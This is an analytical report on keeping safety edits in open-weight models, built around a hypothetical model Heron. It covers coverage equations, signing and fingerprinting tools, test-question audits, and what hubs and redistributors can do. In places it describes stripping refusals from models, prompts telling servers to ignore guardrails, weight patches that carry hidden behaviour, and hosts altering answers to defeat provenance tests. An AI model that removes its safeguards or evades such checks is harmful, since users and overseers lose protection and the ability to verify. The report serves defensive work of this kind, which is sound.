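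Let c be coverage, the share of copies in use that carry the edit. Unprotected copies gain the edit at a monthly rate a. People strip protected copies at a rate s, and replace them with versions that lack the edit at a rate r. A rate of 0.02 means about 2 per cent of the copies concerned each month. Coverage then changes at the rate

dc/dt = a(1 − c) − (s + r)c

The first term is the gains and the second is the losses. Coverage stops changing when the two are equal, at a long-run level of

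c* = a / (a + s + r)

The gap between current and long-run coverage shrinks in proportion to exp(−(a + s + r)t), where t is time in months. Coverage therefore settles faster when the sum of the three rates is larger, and the rates' relative sizes determine its long-run level.

The table starts from an edit that nobody has yet installed. In the last row, every new release includes the edit, so anyone who replaces a copy gets a protected one, whether or not the old copy was protected. If people replace protected and unprotected copies equally often, long-run coverage becomes (a + r) / (a + r + s).

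| | a | s | r | Coverage after a year | Long-run coverage | Months for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 15% | 25% | 8.7 |
| Applying and stripping both ten times as fast | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 56% | 57% | 2.0 |
| Only stripping ten times as fast | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10% | 12% | 4.1 |
| Starting rates, edit in every new release | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 54% | 87.5% | 8.7 |

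### Why the ratio sets a ceiling

Speeding up both applying (a) and stripping (s) raises coverage from 25 to 57 per cent. This happens because replacement stays at 0.05 while the other two rates grow, so it matters less, not because easier edits favour safety. If a and s kept rising in the same proportion, coverage would approach a / (a + s), or 67 per cent. It can exceed that level only if applying speeds up more than stripping.

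If new releases already include the edit, the same tenfold increase in a and s instead lowers long-run coverage, from 87.5 to 71 per cent. This is because replacement now adds protection, and it has less effect when edits are applied and stripped faster. Making edits easier both to apply and to strip therefore moves coverage towards 67 per cent, whether it starts above or below that level.

### Defaults in new releases

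To reach 87.5 per cent coverage without changing the new releases, the application rate a would have to rise 21-fold, to 0.42. Including the edit in only some of the replacement versions also helps. If a share f of them include it, long-run coverage is (a + fr) / (a + s + r), or 56 per cent when f is one half. This gain is almost as large as the gain from making both applying and stripping ten times as fast.

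Including the edit in every new release protects copies slowly, because people get the edit only when they replace their copy for some other reason. After three months, this approach covers 19 per cent of copies, compared with 37 per cent when applying and stripping are both faster. Its coverage becomes the higher of the two only after about 13 months. For an urgent danger, Heron's developer would need a way to reach existing copies as well. Including the edit in every new release also can't fully make up for easy stripping, and coverage settles at 41 per cent if stripping alone becomes ten times as fast.

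Some evidence suggests that defaults matter, though it concerns software and not weights. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year for Ollama servers that were open to anyone, and tracked whether they installed fixes for five security flaws. Of the servers that lacked a given fix, only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent had installed it at the same address by the end of the study. Yet the share of servers running a version older than one of these fixes fell from 55 to 24 per cent in seven months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. Some operators may also have upgraded and changed address at the same time, which would look the same in the data.

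However, not everyone who sets up a new server gets the fix in the latest release. The share of servers without the fix for one 2024 flaw rose from 7.9 to 9.3 per cent over the year because people kept setting up new servers with an old version. Similarly, f can stay below one even when every new release includes the edit, since people can still install old releases.

### Differences between users

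The calculation treats all copies alike, which can greatly overstate the harm from cheap stripping. Suppose a tenth of the copies belong to people who strip models and the rest to people who never do. If the average stripping rate is still 0.01, long-run coverage is 27 per cent. If the strippers then work ten times as fast, coverage falls only to 26 per cent, rather than the 12 per cent found by treating all copies alike, because nine tenths of the copies are unaffected.

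Differences in how often copies gain the edit have the opposite effect and lower coverage. If a tenth of the copies gain it at a rate of 0.2 and the rest never do, the average rate is still 0.02, but long-run coverage is below 8 per cent. This is a serious problem for Heron, because users like the accountant are unlikely ever to install the edit separately.

Copies also differ in how long they stay in service. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, another survey of open Ollama servers, found that 13 per cent of the servers accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all sightings, while 36 per cent appeared only once. Whether most long-running servers are protected may therefore depend on the habits of a fairly small group of operators.

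Many of these servers also held several models, and the average number rose from three to four during 2025. A user who adds an unprotected model may keep the protected one, just as the software projects that Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied usually kept their existing models when they added new ones. The calculation assumes one copy per user, so it cannot show which of the two models would answer a dangerous question.

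### Rates that change

The rates will also change over time. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that growth in downloads of several DeepSeek models slowed after a few weeks, so an edit published after that comes too late for many first downloads.

Models may also be going out of use faster. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 language models in research papers. With each later year of release, the time a model's use stayed above half its peak fell by 23 per cent. If the replacement rate r rose to match, by about 30 per cent a year, it would go from 0.05 to 0.11 in three years. Long-run coverage would then fall from 25 to 14 per cent if new releases lacked the edit, but rise from 87.5 to 93 per cent if they included it. These figures may not carry over exactly, because researchers are not typical users and the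 sample included closed models. But faster replacement makes it matter more whether new releases include the edit.

The provider of a hosted model can force many applications to switch at once by retiring it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found 25-fold spikes in the number of open-source applications switching models after Anthropic retired models on firm dates. When Google gave a movable retirement date for one of its models, applications kept switching at a steady 23 to 29 a week. Heron's developer cannot set a firm retirement date for downloaded copies, because they keep working.

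The rate a can also depend on current coverage. In *Distributed interaction between computer virus and patch* (2017), an earlier model of this general kind, computers get a patch from other computers that already have it, and can lose their protection when a new virus appears. Something similar could happen if redistributors copied safety edits from one another. Suppose a equals 0.08 times current coverage. With the starting values of s and r, long-run coverage is again 25 per cent. But if stripping becomes ten times as fast, the edit dies out because protected copies disappear faster than they pass it on.

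### Costs other than price

A tenfold fall in the price of an edit may increase its use by much less than tenfold. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, compared the prices of hosted models with how much people used them. Models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. At that rate, a model at a tenth of the price would have roughly 12 to 16 per cent more use. If a responded to the price of editing in the same way, long-run coverage would rise from 25 to about 28 per cent. The comparison is loose, since the study concerns the price of running models and doesn't show what happens when one model's price changes. Still, the tenfold increases in the table would require a much stronger response to price than the study found.

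For the tax firm, computing is a small part of the cost of applying an edit. Testing takes more work, which may be one reason people keep old versions. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that customers of hosting services kept using older Qwen and DeepSeek models after newer ones came out. They suggest that a version becomes a stable baseline once it has passed a company's tests, though their data could not confirm this.

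Someone who strips a model for private use has less to check. They can ask a few questions to see whether it still refuses, and a small loss of quality may not matter to them. Cheaper computing and simpler tools will therefore probably increase stripping more than applying. That is the worst outcome for coverage in the table, but the damage will be limited if most users don't want to strip their models.

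### Determined misuse

Coverage is a poor guide to how easily people can find a stripped copy if they look for one, and higher coverage can even come with more uploads of stripped copies. Suppose 100,000 copies of Heron are in use and one in a hundred people who strip a copy uploads the result. With the starting rates, 25,000 copies carry the edit in the long run, and people strip 250 of them a month and upload two or three. When every new release includes the edit, 87,500 copies carry it, so people strip 875 a month and upload about nine. If people then stripped copies at a tenth of that rate, coverage would be near 99 per cent, but a new stripped copy would still appear on a hub about once a month.

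One public copy of a stripped model can be enough for everyone who wants it, and some people can use it without downloading it. Of the 1,643 applications in 10a Labs' survey, 110 mentioned Telegram, where a bot can give many people access to a single stripped model. That model counts as one unprotected copy among thousands, however many people use it.

For this kind of misuse, it is more useful to know how capable the best public stripped model is and how soon after a release it appears. A delay of a few weeks, as with GLM-5.3, gives defenders some time to prepare.

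### Which rates researchers have measured

No published measurements of a, s or r seem to exist for copies of open-weight models in use. The closest evidence for a is Xu and colleagues' study of server software. For the three flaws fixed in 2024, they followed servers for almost a year, and at most 2.90 per cent installed the fix at the same address. With a at 0.02, 21 per cent of unprotected copies would gain the edit in that time. Between 30 and 65 per cent of the servers in the five comparisons disappeared, so the share that installed the fix was higher among those that stayed online, but still no more than about 8 per cent. If people update weights as rarely as they update this software, the invented value of a is too high.

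Evidence on s is weaker. 10a Labs counted uploads of stripped models, but that count does not show what fraction of protected copies people strip. SentinelLABS looked at about 175,000 servers in use and found at least 201 with standard instructions that told the model to ignore its guardrails. This figure is a minimum at one stage of the process, not a monthly rate, and such instructions leave the weights unchanged.

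Researchers know somewhat more about how people change models, but not enough to estimate r. Banyongrakkul and colleagues measured changes per software release and found that replacements were rare. *State of AI* found much faster turnover among customers of hosted models. Even in the groups that stayed longest, users of two closed models, only about 40 per cent remained by the fifth month. If the loss were steady, the monthly rate would be about 0.18, more than three times the invented r. But customers can sometimes switch hosted models just by choosing another name, so the rate for downloaded copies could be far lower.

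The share of new releases that include a given edit should be easier to measure, since developers publish their releases openly, but nobody seems to have measured it. Researchers could also estimate coverage without knowing any of the rates by sampling copies in use, but they would need a reliable way to tell whether each copy carries the edit.

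## How to tell which version is running and whether it carries the edit

The accountant's chat application lists a model called heron-tax-4bit, but the name doesn't show whether the file carries the April edit. Finding out can involve asking whether the file is exactly the one its publisher released, which model it descends from, and whether the edit still works in it. Each question needs its own tool, and a firm answer to one is often weak evidence on the others.

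| Question | Main tool | What the checker needs | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the exact published file? | Hash and signature | The file | The hash no longer matches |
| Which model does it descend from? | Fingerprint | The weights or, for some tests, only the model's answers | Usually still works |
| Does the safety edit still work? | Test questions | A way to ask the model questions | Each compressed copy needs its own test |

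### Hashes and signatures

The quickest check is to compare the file's hash with the one on the download page. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns Heron's 16 gigabytes into a 64-character code, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. The chat application could run this check on the accountant's file in seconds.

An attacker who can replace the file on that page can probably replace the hash next to it too. To guard against this, the publisher can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A model usually consists of several files, so the publisher first lists the path and hash of each one in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, and then signs the manifest. Sigstore, a signing system, lets publishers prove who they are by logging in to an existing account.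 According to *Sentry* (2025), it also keeps a log of identities and signatures that people can consult when they verify a file.

Standards for signing models are recent. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that can sign models of any format or size. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the accompanying standard. The chip company NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle hub also supports OMS, and describes a prototype that signs models automatically on upload.

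Automatic signing could matter a lot, because few publishers have signed models by choice. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21 per cent. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 per cent of 5.87 billion commits to ordinary software, though that figure counts commits rather than repositories and is three years newer.

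Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, found that only 20.2 per cent of signatures on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 68.5 per cent on Maven and all of those on Docker Hub, which has its own signing tools. Maven requires signatures, and nearly every package there has one. News of major attacks had no visible effect on how many developers signed. These figures predate OMS, and nobody seems to have published a count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face.

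A valid signature proves who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Heron's February checkpoint could carry a valid signature from its developer, and the maker of a stripped model can sign the stripped model too. To tell the February weights from the April ones, the application would also need the developer's list matching each hash to a version.

### Compressed copies and bills of materials

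When the redistributor compresses Heron-Tax to four bits, the file's hash changes, even if the redistributor did everything correctly. The tax firm's signature covers only the 16-gigabyte original, so it can't be used to verify the four-gigabyte copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap".

The redistributor can partly solve this problem by signing the compressed file and stating the hash of the model it came from. The accountant then has to trust that statement. Somebody could check it by downloading the original, repeating the compression with the same software and settings, and comparing the hash of the result with that of the redistributor's file. The check works only if the software gives identical output every time, but one person could do it for everyone who uses the file.

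A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a product contains and where the parts came from. CycloneDX, a standard format for software, now covers models and datasets too. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Because the publishers had not supplied these bills, the results measure how much usable information the download pages contain, not how many publishers have adopted the format.

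The average bill scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7. Every bill gave the model's name and version, but only 9.76 per cent had a safety-risk assessment. Almost all had a description, yet only 211 (0.22 per cent) had one with any real content. Some fields, including intended use, were empty in every bill, perhaps partly because the tool failed to extract the information.

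None of the fields that Erfan and colleagues counted records which revision of a parent model someone started from or which safety edits they applied. A complete bill of materials for Heron-Tax could therefore still leave the accountant's question unanswered. Adding the hash of the parent's weights and the hash of any weight difference added to them would help a great deal.

### Declared parents

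People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can name its parent, but Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30 per cent of the models there named one, and that more than 60 per cent had no documentation at all. Some models name no parent because they were trained from scratch. Horwitz and colleagues doubt that stricter rules would solve the problem, because such rules would not help with the millions of models already online.

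Declared parents can also be wrong. Ritch checked 101 of them by comparing weights, and in two cases the model appeared unrelated to its stated parent. Eight other models listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent but were far closer to the base version, which had not been through post-training. Ritch does not claim that these labels are definitely false, but anyone who relied on one might expect refusals that the starting model had never learned.

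Some people may lie about which model another was built from. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider a person who falsely claims that someone else's model was built from theirs in order to gain credit. Their proposed check needs the weights of both models, so an outsider cannot use it on a model that a company hosts without releasing the weights.

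### How modelDNA checks a parent

A fingerprint is a signature, calculated from a model's weights or answers, that helps to identify related models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that fingerprints weights. One of the disputes that prompted the tool was over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE in July 2025. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a pattern in that model's weights and the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores for unrelated models, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

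modelDNA downloads only a sample of the model's weights. A weights file begins with an index of where each matrix is stored, and the tool uses this to fetch 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each matrix. It picks the blocks by a fixed rule based on the matrix's role and layer, so it samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes and needs no graphics chip.

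It then makes four comparisons. The first compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, the pattern at issue in the Pangu dispute. The second compares the short lists of scaling factors and offsets in each layer. The third compares the sampled weights directly by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The last compares singular values, which summarise a matrix and stay the same if someone reorders or rotates it to disguise its origin.

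A formula combines the four results into a probability that the suspect descends from each of 37 well-known models in a reference collection. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed relative, so the tool names a parent only at a probability of 0.90 or more and labels anything from 0.50 to 0.90 as suggestive. If it cannot calculate one of the four comparisons, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so missing data never counts as a match. It also prints the usual scores of unrelated models beside each result.

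In the main test, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 derivatives from a list of eight candidates. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for a wrong one was 0.66. But the test was small. Even if the 107 comparisons were independent, a tool with a true false-match rate of nearly 3 per cent could get through them without an error. On a hub with 441,895 text-generation models, even one false match per thousand would mean about 440 false matches.

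The tool also mistook a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B for a compressed copy. It identified the right parent, but fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that their cosine similarity to the parent's was 0.9998. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original, so in these two cases compression changed the weights more than fine-tuning did. The accountant's 4-bit file would therefore probably match Heron whether or not it contained the April edit.

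That 4-bit copy was in GGUF format. The tool cannot yet unpack the compressed weights in AWQ and GPTQ files, so it reports insufficient evidence.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

The same fingerprints can show what went into a merge. Most merging methods combine the parents' weights in roughly fixed proportions. If y is the merged model's sample and x₁ and x₂ are the parents' samples, then

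y ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, with a₁ + a₂ = 1

Parents fine-tuned from the same model are almost identical, so tiny errors can make the estimated proportions very inaccurate. Bin Adil and Aamir avoid this problem by first subtracting the shared starting model from every model, which leaves only what each parent changed.

Suppose two sampled weights are (0.50, 0.30) in Heron, (0.54, 0.30) in Heron-Tax, (0.50, 0.32) in a coding version and (0.52, 0.31) in the merge. Subtracting Heron's weights shows that the tax version changed by (0.04, 0), the coding version by (0, 0.02) and the merge by (0.02, 0.01). The merge therefore contains half of each change.

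The makers of Monarch-7B published its merge proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result ambiguous, because the mixture removed only 22 per cent of the mismatch left by the best single parent, and the tool requires at least 30 per cent to report a merge. It uses this threshold because adding even an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little.

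Someone has to supply the list of possible parents, and the answer can mislead if the list is incomplete. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's real parent, the calculation gave a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent. With a complete list, the proportions can guide repairs. If a merge is half corrected Heron-Tax and half an uncorrected model, its maker knows to add the missing half of the safety edit.

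### Spanner and tests that use only answers

modelDNA's direct comparison of sampled weights requires two models of the same shape. Ritch's tool, Spanner, can compare models that differ in size and split text into different fragments. It describes each layer by how that layer relates the fragments both models share, and it ignores changes that don't affect a model's answers, such as reordering neurons. It reports a distance from 0 to about 1.57, the value for unrelated models.

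In a test against pairs of models from different developers, Spanner identified 98.8 per cent of 83 known parent–child pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. PhyloLM, an older method that uses only models' answers, identified 66.3 per cent. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of Heron's size with one another would take 17 hours and cost $30, excluding the downloads, which would total about 16 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Spanner cannot show which of two models came first, and Ritch did not test it against attempts to hide a model's origin.

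These distances also give an idea of how small an edit can be compared with ordinary changes.

| Change to the model | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| 10 steps of fine-tuning | 0.0046 |
| 100 steps of fine-tuning | 0.0176 |
| 8-bit compression | 0.020 |
| 4-bit compression | 0.258 |
| 3-bit compression | 0.528 |

Suppose the April edit is as small as 10 steps of fine-tuning, a distance of 0.0046. Ritch notes that the combined distance of unrelated changes is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares. A 4-bit copy of corrected Heron would then be 0.25800 from the corrected checkpoint and √(0.258² + 0.0046²) = 0.25804 from the February one. Spanner's approximations can shift a distance by more than that difference, so its results could not show which version the redistributor had compressed.

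A hosting company's customers can't compare a model's weights, but they can compare its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a suspect model's answers agree with those of a possible parent more often than with those of unrelated models. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, refine this idea by looking for shared mistakes, since two models that give the same rare wrong answers are more likely to be related than two that give the same right ones. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they pick 40 that the parent confidently gets wrong in an unusual way, regardless of the order of the options.

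In one example, Qwen2.5-7B's chat version matched 39 of its parent's 40 answers, while an unrelated Qwen model matched 10. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Its advantage over older methods depended partly on question format. When every model received the questions as plain text, Stemma identified 89.8 per cent and the best older method 81.6 per cent.

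Checking one suspect takes 38 seconds, but a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high for searching an entire hub. If Heron has 43 derivatives among 441,895 models, the test would flag about 38 of them and wrongly flag about 4,400 unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody has changed the suspect's answers to hide the relationship. Their candidate questions come from a public collection, so an evasive host could change the model's answers to them, although an evaluator could use private questions instead.

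Two models can also give similar answers without sharing weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers. A model distilled from Heron may make the same mistakes as Heron but share none of its weights, so Heron's weight difference would not work on it. Checking both weights and answers would reveal such a case.

### Looking for the edit in the weights

A fingerprint that still matches after compression and fine-tuning will also match after a small safety edit. It can therefore show that the accountant's file belongs to Heron's family, but not which version it came from.

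A narrower check is possible for someone who has the February weights, the published weight difference D and the suspect's weights. They subtract the February weights from the suspect's to get X, everything that has changed, and then calculate how much of D it contains:

k = (X · D) / (D · D)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The value of k should be near 1 if the edit is fully present, near 0.5 after an equal merge with an unedited model, and near 0 if the edit is absent.

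Suppose the edit changes two weights by D = (0.02, −0.01), and the tax firm's training changes them by (0.01, 0.02). With the edit, X is (0.03, 0.01), so k = (X · D) / (D · D) = 0.0005 / 0.0005 = 1. Without the edit, X is (0.01, 0.02) and k is 0. These values are exact because the firm's changes are at right angles to D. Real changes will not be exactly at right angles, but Bin Adil and Aamir note that changes from separate training runs usually come close.

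The check can work where an overall distance fails because it measures change only in the direction of the edit. Suppose an edit raises 130,188 weights by 0.002 each, and 4-bit rounding uses steps of 0.0107. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the edit, they will usually shift k by less than 0.01. This is only a calculation, and someone would have to test the check on real safety edits before relying on it.

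Even a reliable k would show only that the edit is present in the weights, since fine-tuning can cancel its effect. Someone could also add D to a stripped model to make it look protected. Conversely, k could be near zero in a model that gives safe advice if the tax firm fixed the medicine problem with its own training.

### Testing the edit with questions

The direct way to find out whether the edit works is to ask the model about medicines. Suppose an evaluator asks 300 questions that call for a warning and gets no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of this result is

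(1 − p)³⁰⁰

That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent, so the evaluator can put a 95 per cent upper limit of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. With no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 questions. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

A limit of one per cent may still be too high. If people ask copies of the model 10,000 such questions a day, that limit would allow up to 100 dangerous answers daily. It also applies only to questions like those in the test. Asking about ten pairs of medicines in thirty wordings each gives 300 answers but covers only ten pairs. A model that refuses everything would also pass, so the evaluator needs to include harmless questions.

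Recognising the edit can take fewer questions than proving that the model is safe. Suppose February's Heron gives dangerous answers to 20 per cent of the test questions. Its chance of answering 30 in a row safely is 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800, so 30 safe answers would be strong evidence that something had fixed the problem. But if the February version gave dangerous answers to only 2 per cent, it would answer all 30 safely more often than not, so the same result would be very weak evidence of a fix.

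Heron's developer could make the check easier by publishing the questions on which the February and April checkpoints differ most, along with both checkpoints' answers. The redistributor could then ask each compressed copy these questions and see which checkpoint's answers it matched more closely. The developer should keep some questions private, because someone could train a model to pass the public ones.

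Such tests find only the problems that somebody thought to look for. Mendoza-Smith showed in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (2026) that a weight patch can deliver the promised improvement and also carry behaviour nobody requested. Patches therefore also need auditing and a record of where they came from.

### Combining a test with a hash

One evaluator can test the redistributor's file on behalf of users like the accountant, who won't test the model with 300 questions about pills themselves. Two files with the same hash contain the same weights, so the evaluator can publish the results alongside the file's hash. The chat application could then calculate the hash of the accountant's copy, look it up and show a warning if the file had failed or nobody had tested it. Testing all 43 derivatives in Heron's imaginary family on 300 harmful and 300 harmless questions each would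 take 25,800 answers, however many people had downloaded them.

The result would hold only while the application ran the model in much the same way as the evaluator did. An application can add instructions to ignore the guardrails without changing the hash of the weights, and SentinelLABS found such instructions on some of the servers it surveyed. Customers of a hosting company have no file to hash, so they would have to repeat the questions from time to time, since the company could switch to another version after a test.

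## Who can make a safety edit last

Heron's developer, the hub, the redistributor, the hosting companies and the makers of chat applications each control part of how the April edit reaches the accountant's laptop. Governments can impose legal duties on any of them. None of them can make the edit permanent, but some can reach far more copies than others, and some of their methods burden ordinary users much more.

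### Developers

Heron's developer can help most by including the edit in every later release, along with improvements that people want. Most software users seem to get security fixes through routine updates like these. But a newer release won't necessarily have refusals that are harder to strip, since Young found no consistent trend between older and newer models.

The burden falls on users who want the new abilities but not the edit, such as a pharmacist whose harmless questions the new Heron refuses. The developer can reduce this burden by keeping the edit narrow and publishing its effect on harmless questions. It can also keep correcting older checkpoints for people who can't move to the new one, and announce when that support will end. The tax firm would then know how long it can keep building on the February version.

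The developer can also publish an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and the fix. A good advisory would include the hashes of the affected files, the weight difference and some test questions, in a format that programs can read. In Hasan and colleagues' data, software projects that used a bot to act on published warnings adopted fixes sooner. But models have no standard database of warnings for such a bot to read.

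Advisories can also help attackers. Few people gain anything from learning that the February checkpoint gives bad advice about pills, but attackers who read that a model explains how to make a nerve agent would know which checkpoint to keep. The developer can limit this risk by naming only the general type of harm and sharing the test prompts privately with hubs and evaluators.

Licences can bind people the developer has never met. Some Open RAIL licences, which combine free access with limits on use, require users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of a model. That is close to a legal duty to install safety edits, though a hospital could claim that replacing a tested version with an untested one would be unreasonable. Google's terms for its early Gemma models prohibited attempts to circumvent safety filters, but someone who edits refusals out of the weights could claim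 that a "filter" means separate screening software.

No developer seems to have publicly enforced either term against someone who skipped an update or stripped a model. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their use policies. People stripped Gemma despite Google's terms. Gemma accounted for 17 per cent of the stripped models that 10a Labs could trace to a Western base model, second only to Meta's Llama at 52 per cent.

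A developer can't see what people do with a file on their own laptops, but a hub can see public uploads. Hugging Face has enforced another party's terms at least once. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, one of the company's founders removed a model that imitated the Chinese president's singing, citing the terms of separate software it was built on. Similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed up.

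Licence restrictions most affect people who read and obey them. They also add legal work when each developer writes its own licence. *GLM-5.3* has a licence named after the model, so a company's lawyers can't rely on their knowledge of a standard licence such as MIT.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy bans material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove files and suspend accounts, and uploaders who disagree can complain to the company.

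In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised in its name as stripped for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which people could download after accepting some conditions. The maker reported that this second version refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. The account also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1.

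The policy depends on what a model is "designed" for, and a stripped model can serve many purposes. If the hub judges purpose by the name and description, an uploader can comply by rewriting them without changing the weights. This standard still has some value, because fewer people will come across a model advertised for crime. But Hugging Face did not apply it consistently. Stokel-Walker found other models openly marketed for cyberattacks, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

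Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* had earlier found dozens of models for making sexual images of celebrities, which the policy also forbids.

Hugging Face could judge models by their behaviour instead. It could test every capable new upload with a fixed set of harmful requests and restrict any model that refuses almost none of them. However, this rule would also apply to models that nobody had stripped, such as base models and GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's test tasks. The hub would have to restrict those too, or explain why they are more acceptable than models whose refusals were removed.

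NVIDIA may soon control these decisions. The chipmaker agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase was still pending on 4 December, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that NVIDIA hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA could adopt a stricter rule on stripped models without breaking that promise. It benefits when more people run models on its chips, so it has a reason to keep the hub permissive, but as a large public company it also has more to lose from a scandal.

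### Redistributors as a point of control

10a Labs argues that repackaging is the most concentrated step in the supply of stripped models. Many accounts produce these models, but three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, so changes at those three would affect more of the supply than similar action against producers.

The figures support a weaker version of this argument. Suppose each compressed copy has an independent 52 per cent chance of coming from one of the three accounts, and all three delete their stripped models. A model with two copies would lose both 27 per cent of the time. A model with nine copies, roughly the average for models from the most widely copied producer, would lose all of them only 0.3 per cent of the time. The deletions would therefore remove many obscure models but leave nearly all the popular ones available.

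The lost copies would also be easy to replace, since other people can compress the originals again as long as those remain. Compression is routine work, and 10a Labs attributes the concentration to automated systems and teamwork, not to any rare skill.

Models can also move to another site. Civitai, a site for image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. With advance notice from Civitai, users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models before the ban took effect and uploaded them elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. For language models, Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises a service that shares files directly between users' computers, so that no single owner can take them down. Its recent entries included a Qwen model named after Weidmann's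 stripping tool.

These examples show that models survive removal. But a takedown can still reduce casual use, even if every file survives somewhere, because someone who types "uncensored" into a search box is far less motivated than someone who joins an archiving campaign. 10a Labs' data cannot measure this effect, because they don't include models that people move to other hubs or share privately.

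Much of the harm from closing these accounts would fall on lawful users. Closing one of the three would remove about 70 other conversions for every stripped model. Another large redistributor is a community of about 4,000 members who convert models for Apple's chips. Deleting only the stripped files would do less damage, but security researchers and others with legitimate reasons to use them would also lose access.

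Redistributors are probably more useful for spreading safety edits than for blocking stripped models. Hugging Face could tell them when a parent model has changed, and put a warning on compressed copies made from the old version. The largest accounts already have automated systems that can rebuild those copies. Users like the accountant aren't trying to avoid the edit, so there is little risk that the old file will move elsewhere. Hospitals and others who need the old version could still get it if Hugging Face kept it available under a clear label. The main costs would be computing and testing.

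### Hosting companies and application makers

A company that hosts Heron can replace the February checkpoint with the corrected one for all its customers at once. It can also screen questions and answers with separate software, which keeps working even if fine-tuning or compression has cancelled the edit. Similarly, the makers of the accountant's chat application could have it show a warning to ask a pharmacist whenever a question mentioned two medicines, whichever version of Heron was running on the laptop.

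Such a filter is easy to update, but it has little information about the user. After the July 2026 break-in, guardrails on hosted American models at first hindered Hugging Face's security team because they could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker", according to the company's statement quoted by The Stack. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 log entries. A hosting company could reduce this problem by verifying security teams' identities and giving them a looser filter, but it would have to do so before an attack, while there is time.

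Some companies use their central control to sell stripped models. Venice.ai offers 144 models, according to 10a Labs, including a GLM model stripped with Weidmann's tool. The uncensored Mistral model it commissioned reportedly refuses 2.2 per cent of requests, and the company charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored products. Customers don't need a graphics chip or to know how to run a model, so the memory requirements of the largest models no longer stop anyone from using them.

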